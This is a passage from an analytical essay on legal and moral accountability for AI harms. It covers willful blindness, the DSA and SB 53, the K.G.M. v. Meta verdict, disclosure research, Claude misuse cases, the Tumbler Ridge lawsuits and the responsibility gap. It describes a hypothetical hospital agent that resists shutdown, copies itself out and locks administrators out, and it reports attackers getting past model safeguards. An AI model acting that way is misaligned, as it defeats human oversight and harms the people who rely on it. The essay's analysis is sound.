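The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to companies in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about patents. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He found nothing. The Court set two conditions for willful blindness:

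- The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The manufacturer met both. The Court stressed that recklessness is not enough.

Under this test, a company could not plead ignorance if it cancelled a study because the early results looked bad, or if it hired auditors and hid the relevant data from them. But X-corp might not meet the test. Its managers put off an inquiry, which is not clearly a deliberate action, and nothing in the story shows that they thought harm was highly probable. The firm with a 20% suspicion would probably not meet it either. A court could still find either company reckless or negligent. The willful blindness test therefore stops a company from moving from Type 4 to Type 3 by blatantly avoiding the facts, but it doesn't cover the more ordinary case in which busy managers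 never ask.

### Laws that make companies look

Lawmakers can avoid the question of what a company believed by requiring it to investigate. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to the rule that X-corp's auditors needed. Since August 2023, it has required online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year the risks from their design and algorithms, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being. The platforms must reduce the risks they find, pay for a yearly independent audit and publish reports on both. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how a recommendation algorithm works and how the company tested it.

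The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, they have had to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce risks to society.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, and the published text shows what it had promised to look for.

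SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger, even when the company has broken no other law. That matters because California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct, and X-corp's conduct was legal. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and must keep them informed about the response. Managers who have to reply to a warning will find it harder to claim later that they never received it.

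The Californian law wouldn't have helped X-corp's employees, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. This excludes slow harm to the relationships of millions of people. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, which by itself gives them a reason not to look for incidents.

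### K.G.M. v. Meta

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles had to decide what Meta and YouTube knew. The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers, was 20 years old. She told the jury that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child (Fortune, 2026). According to *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, she blamed her compulsive use on infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She said this use led to anxiety, depression, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. Only some of these features involve AI, but the tree covers harm from algorithms more broadly.

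K.G.M. sued for negligence and for negligent failure to warn. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta, the owner of Instagram, and Google, the owner of YouTube. Both relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this defence in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led K.G.M. to other people's content. Kuhl replied that the feature itself could have harmed her and that a jury should decide whether it did. No one disputed that K.G.M. and her mother had never seen a safety warning about Instagram. Her mother learned of the dangers from a television programme.

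Much of the trial concerned what executives knew and wanted. The television station KQ2 reports that K.G.M.'s lawyer showed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, an internal document from 2022 that projected a rise in average daily use of Instagram from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said the figures were expectations, not goals. The document shows a motive, but not that anyone expected harm. The evidence on beauty filters, some of which imitate plastic surgery, bears more directly on whether Meta knew of the danger. *Zuckerberg, Mosseri & Top Tech Execs Testify in Social Media Addiction Trials*, an account by the campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation, says that Zuckerberg faced evidence that all 18 of Meta's internal experts agreed about the filters' dangers.

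Other documents have come out in the wider litigation over social media, though the K.G.M. jury may not have seen them all. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) quotes a message in which a Meta researcher allegedly told a colleague that Instagram "is a drug". The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on its optional reminders to take a break. The prediction is more telling than the message, because the message might never have reached anyone in charge, while the prediction shows that Meta offered a safety feature it expected almost no teenagers to use.

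On 25 March the jury answered yes to all seven questions about Meta in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). It found that Meta had negligently designed or operated Instagram and had failed to give adequate warnings, and that each of these had harmed K.G.M. It also found that Google's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. One question was, in effect, whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to children. A yes fits Type 4 if Meta knew and Type 3 if it only should have known, so the answer doesn't distinguish indifference from a mistake.

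On a separate *Verdict Form* about damages, the jury found by "clear and convincing evidence" that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In California, malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, even if the defendant didn't intend to injure anyone. This definition is very close to Type 4. To obtain punitive damages from a company, a plaintiff must also tie such conduct to an officer, director or managing agent, which is one reason the executives' knowledge mattered so much.

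The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The Daily Journal reports that the jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages, and a civil verdict in California requires at least nine votes.

Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict, and she refused in June. She found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of its young users, and that YouTube had put profits ahead of safety concerns, according to passages the plaintiff's lawyers quote in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). The court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, according to Insurance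 Journal (2026).

Meta appealed in July. It maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google appealed within a week, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the case yet.

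If the verdict stands, it will show that a jury can find corporate indifference from internal documents and the absence of warnings, without a confession. The jury decided only what happened to one person, so the verdict won't show harm on a societal scale.

### What companies tell investors

Few harms lead to a trial that exposes internal documents. Company filings offer a broader but shallower record of what companies say they expect. Companies that sell shares to the US public must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about their material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these warnings with what later went wrong.

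They collected 9,001 incidents of AI-caused harm since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in such incidents. They sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the 24 risk types of Slattery and colleagues' AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident, so they could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk in advance and whether it did so in its next filing.

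| | In the next filing | Not in the next filing |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | 845 | 7 |
| **Not disclosed before** | 99 | 950 |

Half of the incidents, 950, belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after.

Two AI models did most of the sorting, so the result depends on their accuracy. Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The main model's agreement with a human was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. The two models agreed well with each other about the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) and less consistently about which company had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). Broader categories match more incidents to a company's warnings, but even if a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of incidents would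 still have none.

Filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers, unreliable behaviour and security flaws, but only 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information or democracy or concentrate power. Two incidents at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in November 2024 show the contrast. Its chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in its filings before or afterwards.

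Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for social system harms, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. The gap also appears within single companies, so it isn't merely a result of careless companies causing the social harms. Meta, for example, had warned in advance of the risk type in 61% of its system failures but only 4% of its social system harms.

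Allmendinger and colleagues think cost explains this. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, and somewhat under half of privacy incidents had filings. When an algorithm weakens a country's press, the harm falls on the public, and perhaps nobody has a claim. A recent ruling in the social media litigation fits this pattern. A California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, although K.G.M. had won damages for harm to herself.

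This is evidence that companies have weak incentives to attend to social harms, but not that they are indifferent in the Type 4 sense. Disclosure under securities law depends on what matters to investors, and an incident that devastates a small newspaper may be trivial to a company of Alphabet's size. A company that lawfully leaves such a harm out of its filings may have studied it carefully and spent money on preventing it, or may not know it exists. Allmendinger and colleagues say that a missing warning doesn't show a breach of duty. They observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost the companies or what managers knew.

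Incidents that companies did warn about are better evidence for one part of Type 4, because a company that told investors about a risk can hardly claim later that it never considered that risk. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because it warned of accidents involving its driver-assistance features. But a general warning doesn't prove that managers expected a substantial risk from a particular product, and many warnings look routine. After 88% of the 845 incidents that filings covered throughout, the company left the relevant passage unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

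Costs can change what counts as material. The K.G.M. award is far too small to matter to Meta's investors. But according to Hilbert, social media companies face about 10,000 similar personal injury claims. If each ended in the same $6 million award, which is very unlikely, the total would be $60 billion, and no company could leave that out of its filings.

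## Who answers when criminals or states use AI as a weapon?

In Types 5 (criminal weaponization) and 6 (state weaponization) of the Critch-Russell tree, the AI's creators intend harm. The types differ only in whether the creators act for a state.

Critch and Russell give only a technical reason for treating states separately. They think that measures to keep criminals from misusing AI would also stop states without strong AI laboratories, but not more capable states. Accountability is another reason, because a state can arrest, try and imprison a criminal, but few bodies can do anything similar to a state. The law on criminals is usually clear, and the difficulty is catching them. But even when everyone knows that a state is responsible, there may be no court to take the case to.

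Type 6 covers states that intend harm when they use AI, and Type 5 covers everyone else who does, whether or not the harm is justified. An army that defends its country with armed drones belongs in Type 6 along with the invader, because both intend harm. Rebels who take up arms against a brutal government belong in Type 5.

### Makers who meant no harm

The tree's focus on creators works for a terrorist group that writes its own software, but most criminals use general products that somebody else made. In Critch and Russell's own examples of Type 5, someone adapts a delivery-drone program so that the drones carry explosives, or alters a therapy program so that it traumatizes people. The original makers intended no harm, so the tree, read literally, puts both cases somewhere in Types 2 to 4.

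Real cases raise the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' security analyses show malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described one case of each kind in 2025.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes a criminal who used Claude to steal personal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and how much to demand. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a new tool to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities. The report doesn't name the criminal or mention an arrest.

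In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. It had "high confidence" that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts and told the victims and the authorities. China's government says it opposes hacking, and no court has ruled on the matter.

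Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers misused. The company had reason to look vigilant, and perhaps also to make its model look capable. Some outside security researchers complained that the November report contained too little technical detail for them to verify it. Neither attack clearly did harm on a societal scale, though many such attacks together could.

The tree would classify both cases as Type 4, willful indifference, because Anthropic is a unified creator that expects its models to have a major impact, has often warned that people could misuse them, and intends no harm. The tree would therefore not distinguish a thief from a foreign government, although Critch and Russell included a question for that purpose.

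### Two ways to repair the tree

One fix is to count anyone who adapts a tool as a creator. Critch and Russell seem to intend this, because in discussing Type 5 they ask how to prevent people from "intentionally" modifying AI systems for harmful purposes. The person who refits the delivery drones would then be the creator of a new weapon, and the drone company would no longer count as responsible.

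This repair works well when someone retrains a free AI model to commit fraud, but less well when someone just types requests into a finished product. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a crime hasn't adapted it, though the extortionist might have, by giving Claude lasting instructions and building tools with it. The repair also conflicts with the tree's diagram, which lists an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. And if the drone company is left out entirely, nobody asks whether it should have made its program harder to misuse.

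The alternative is to ask the questions separately about the developer, who made the AI; the deployer, who offered it to others; and the user. "Do the creators intend harm?" becomes "Did this party intend harm?", and the other questions change the same way. The answers for Anthropic's two cases and an invented one would be as follows.

| Case | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude | Type 4 | Type 4 (also Anthropic) | Type 5 |
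| Spying with Claude | Type 4 | Type 4 (also Anthropic) | Type 6, if Anthropic is right about China |
| A criminal retrains a free model and sells it to a gang of fraudsters | Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the makers expected | Type 5 | Type 5 |

Classifying an event separately for each party means it no longer has a single type. Three parties and six types give 6³ = 216 possible combinations, so the tree loses much of its simplicity. But several parties can be at fault for one harm, and regulators already think this way. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives different duties to providers and deployers of AI systems.

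Asking the questions again is the better fix because it distinguishes the criminal from the government while still considering the developer's role. Type 4 would be a harsh label for a developer that monitored its product and shut the attackers out, so the tree would need another question about whether a party that foresaw misuse took reasonable steps against it. Courts are now having to decide which steps are reasonable.

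### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, but the company did not alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) gives this account, drawing on the Guardian.

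Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued in a federal court in California on 2 September. They say OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September. It accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, as well as a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

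The province alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation is based on whistleblowers' accounts to the Wall Street Journal, as Bot Mutiny notes, and no court has tested it. OpenAI says its reviewers did not see "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

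American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, because the therapist has a special relationship with the patient. California later limited the duty to serious threats against victims the therapist could reasonably identify.

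The survivors' best argument is that OpenAI, like the psychologist, had information that perhaps nobody else had. But ChatGPT's users are not OpenAI's patients, and it isn't public whether the flagged conversations pointed to any particular victim. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes a conflict between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. A company that reported every alarming conversation would send police to the homes of novelists and people only venting their anger.

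A hypothetical example illustrates how serious that conflict is. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot and 90 of them, or one in ten million, are planning an attack. An automatic filter catches 81 of them but also flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 90,000 innocent people. Reporting everyone it flags to the police would be absurd. But if human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent users and none of the dangerous ones, the company would be left with 81 dangerous users and about 900 innocent ones. Roughly one report in twelve would be justified, a rate many people would accept to prevent a massacre.

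The Tumbler Ridge account had already reached human reviewers, which weakens any defence based on the number of users. It remains an open question whether a company may set its own threshold for calling the police. The survivors would also have to show that a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later. It is also unclear how a court would divide the damages between a dead killer and a company.

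Kitson reports an allegation that the shooter obtained tactical advice from ChatGPT. If this is true, OpenAI's position would be weaker, because a court could treat the case as one about a dangerous product and OpenAI could no longer say that it had merely failed to rescue strangers.

The chat history would settle much of this. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share it with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In Bovens's terms, a forum that can't get answers can't hold an actor to account. A lawsuit can change that, because a US court can order a company to hand over evidence.

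### Why states are hard to sue

British Columbia could sue a Californian company in California without much difficulty. But a Californian suing a foreign government there would face sovereign immunity, the rule that a court can't hear a case against a foreign state unless that state has agreed or the law makes an exception.

Governments also have immunity in their own courts. The US government gave up part of its immunity in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue when a federal employee's carelessness injures them. But the Act excludes claims over policy judgments, combat by the armed forces in wartime, and injuries suffered in a foreign country. If the US military attacked a wedding party abroad because its AI misidentified the guests as enemy soldiers, the victims' families would have no claim under the Act.

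The main American statute on lawsuits against foreign governments is the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. It has a narrow exception to immunity for some injuries in the United States. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), an American citizen living in Maryland said that Ethiopia had used spyware to record what he did on his home computer. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because part of the alleged wrong, including the planning and sending of the spyware, took place abroad. A company harmed in the 2025 spying campaign would probably lose a suit against China for the same reason.

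International law does hold states responsible, at least on paper. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act if two conditions hold:

- The conduct is attributable to the state. This includes the acts of its officials, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- The conduct breaches one of the state's international obligations.

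The state must then stop the violation and make full reparation. Unlike the tree, the articles set no general requirement of intent. If a software fault sent a state's AI-guided missile across a border, the state might be responsible even if it meant no harm, depending on the rule it broke.

Both conditions are hard to meet for the spying campaign. A company's "high confidence" that a government sponsored the hackers doesn't prove that the government directed them. Even if the government did direct them, there may have been no breach, because no general treaty bans peacetime spying.

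Enforcement is even harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels known as the Contras. It didn't attribute the Contras' own abuses to the United States, because it found no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations involved. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Weaker states have no veto, so a state's accountability depends partly on its power. Other governments can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or charge individual hackers, and an international tribunal can sometimes try a commander for war crimes.

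### Suppliers to governments

People who can't sue a state may try to sue the company that equipped it. In the United States, such a company may have its own protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if

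1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

This is the government contractor defence. The Court reasoned that the government must be free to make its own trade-offs between safety and military performance, and that without the defence, suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government.

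The defence suits a helicopter hatch better than an AI model, because a government can approve a drawing of a hatch but nobody can write precise specifications for everything a language model will do. A developer that sold the army a version of its ordinary commercial model would struggle to meet the first condition. Under the third condition, a military supplier must have given warnings to use the defence, whereas VandeHei and Allen observed that a company's warnings to the public can become evidence against it.

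Companies that supply foreign governments have less legal protection than the governments themselves. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to government agencies, over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it shared its customers' immunity, but American courts rejected the argument. In May 2025 a California jury ordered NSO to pay about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but banned the company from targeting WhatsApp again. The case shows that a supplier can be held liable even when its customers cannot be sued, although NSO's spyware is not an AI system in the usual sense.

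Regulation often exempts the military as well. The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The contract between a government and its supplier is therefore one of the few ways to set limits on military AI in advance.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic fought over such a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

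In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

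Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the company's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own product. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

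In Washington, an appeals court upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect.

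On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

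The government's supporters have a serious argument about accountability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic itself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

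The weak point in this argument is the word "lawful". The executive branch usually decides for itself, at least at first, whether its secret operations are lawful, and immunity rules block lawsuits by many of its victims. If the law does not yet adequately address AI surveillance, as Anthropic believes, a promise to obey it offers little protection.

Yet Anthropic's restrictions were a weak safeguard too. According to Lin's order, they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The restrictions would have worked only if officials complied or somebody reported a breach.

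Refusing also did little to limit what the department can do with AI in general. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. Thompson wouldn't accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse for a company that agreed to everything. But the department's response shows how much a company can lose when it refuses and its competitors don't.

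If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance anyway, the tree would have put the harm in Type 4, because Anthropic, the creator, foresaw the risk but did not intend the harm. Asking the questions separately would put the department in Type 6 if it meant to harm the people it watched, but might put it in Type 3 or 4 if it sincerely meant to protect the public.

### Programs that resist tampering

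For Type 5, Critch and Russell suggest releasing AI programs in a form that nobody can take apart. Their example is a program D that describes any picture in words. The developers don't want strangers to use it to study individuals, so they train a simpler program A to judge whether a picture is acceptable, and combine the two:

SD(x) = D(x) if A(x) is true, and otherwise "unacceptable scene"

A skilled attacker could open up SD and run D without the check. To prevent this, the developers release a scrambled version, Ob(SD), which gives the same output as SD for every input but hides its inner workings. Cryptographers have studied a strong form of this called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under it, if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. Critch and Russell admitted in 2023 that the method was too inefficient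 to be practical, and it has not become a normal way to release large AI models.

Companies get the same separation more crudely by keeping the model on their own computers and letting people use it over the internet. Users can't remove the check because they never have the program. But the extortionist and the spies got harmful work past Claude's safeguards without taking the model apart. Perfect scrambling would not have stopped them, because it prevents people from removing the check A but doesn't make the check better at recognizing misuse.

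Scrambling would be most useful for models that anyone can download, since users can retrain those to ignore their safeguards. For such models, leaving forbidden material out of the training data has held up better than Critch and Russell's own idea. They had called this approach naive and doubted it would work, because a model might work out the missing part for itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of small language models. Retraining the models on up to 300 million words and word fragments of such text did not restore the missing knowledge, while earlier safeguards failed much sooner. The models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. Filtering also suits rare, specialized knowledge better than fraud or hacking, which draw on skills that honest users need as well.

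### AI mediators

Critch and Russell accept that such measures won't restrain a powerful state, so they look instead for ways to reduce states' reasons to fight. They propose AI systems that help countries negotiate, but call the idea a long shot.

One proposal is to start with a video game. Alice can see the goal but has no controller, and Bob has the controller but can't see the goal. Alice can write to Bob for a points penalty, or send a message suggested by an AI assistant called Medi without one. The team's score is Bob's game score minus Alice's penalties, so Medi does well by learning to suggest messages that convey what Alice means. In a later version, both players have their own goals, and Medi can propose contracts between them.

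Even a good mediator faces a conflict between reaching a deal and being fair. Suppose two countries dispute a patch of seabed. The first country's experts think there is an 80% chance that it holds gas, and the second country's experts think the chance is 20%. Medi proposes that the second country pay the first $10 billion if there is gas, and receive $10 billion if there is none. Each side calculates an average gain of

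0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $10 billion = $6 billion

and signs happily. But if the first country's experts are right, the second can expect to lose $6 billion. A mediator that refused to propose such deals might find that nobody wanted to sign anything.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), an AI system wrote statements meant to win the agreement of small groups of ordinary people in Britain who disagreed about public policy. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. That advantage is modest, and the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. States often go to war because neither side trusts the other to keep a promise, a problem that better wording doesn't solve.

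Critch and Russell's own story of the Corrupt Mediator, whose software made governments dependent on it, is a reason for caution. A real mediator would also probably be built in one of the few countries with strong AI laboratories, and the other side in a dispute would have good reason to ask whom the developer answers to.

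## Who is responsible when the AI itself does the harm?

The Critch-Russell tree has no separate type for an AI that causes harm against everyone's wishes, because none of its questions is about whether the AI did what anyone wanted.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that looks after hospitals' computer networks, and trains it to keep them running without interruption. Administrators sometimes shut the agent down for maintenance, which counts as an interruption. In time the agent copies itself to outside computers and locks the administrators out. When they try to remove it, hospitals across the country lose access to their records. The type of this harm depends entirely on the agent's makers:

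- Type 1 if there was no single company, because volunteers wrote the agent and each hospital assembled its own version.
- Type 2 if the company expected only a handful of customers.
- Type 3 if the company expected to serve every hospital in the country and thought the agent was safe.
- Type 4 if the company's own tests had shown the agent resisting shutdown, and it sold the agent anyway.

Critch and Russell mention this danger under Type 3, noting that an AI system can have an incentive to stop its user from turning it off. A military agent that attacked its own side would be Type 6, because its creators intended to harm someone, though not the people it harmed.

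Sorting by the makers helps here because fines and prison sentences work on people and companies, and because an investigator can classify the harm without first settling whether software can have intentions. But it groups very different dangers together. The email helper that made its users anxious and the hospital agent could both be Type 3. The email company could withdraw its product, but the hospital agent would work against its withdrawal. Preventing that requires containment and shutdown controls that the agent can't defeat, and the tree doesn't cover whether people can still stop the system. Yampolskiy's category "independently" and Critch and Krueger's "involuntary deployment" at least covered such cases.

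Some philosophers doubt another assumption behind the tree, that a unified creator can fairly be held responsible for what the AI did.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would cause harm for which nobody could justly be responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.
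2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and the operator who follows the manual takes over responsibility. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules by which it acts. Its manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do in a particular situation, and neither can its operator.
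4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap.

In one of his examples, lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but not that any particular passenger will get a lift soon. The lifts learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work, and a better programmer would not have removed them.

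Matthias accepts that blameless accidents already happen. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

The argument is weakest in its treatment of probabilities. In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict a machine's behaviour statistically, for example by knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he dismisses it because it does not rule out errors. Yet people are often responsible for harms they could predict only as rates. A drug company can't say which patients will have a bad reaction, but it can still be at fault for selling the drug without a warning. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he says the lift manufacturer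 might be responsible for *selling* the lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. If so, the gap is much narrower than it first appears, because it covers only harms that the maker could not reasonably have anticipated even as a general risk.

Whether the third premise holds also depends on the machine. If a language model's parameters stay fixed after release, its developer can test the exact model that customers will use, though not on every possible input.

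### Designing control in

Some philosophers accept the gap but deny that it matters much. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view from Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. On this view, they can accept the same from AI as long as its makers reduce the risk as far as the technology allows and don't expose anyone to an unfair share of it. A book chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

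Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for AI. They also object to letting technical experts decide how much risk is unavoidable. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of other doctors, partly because professionals may judge their colleagues too kindly.

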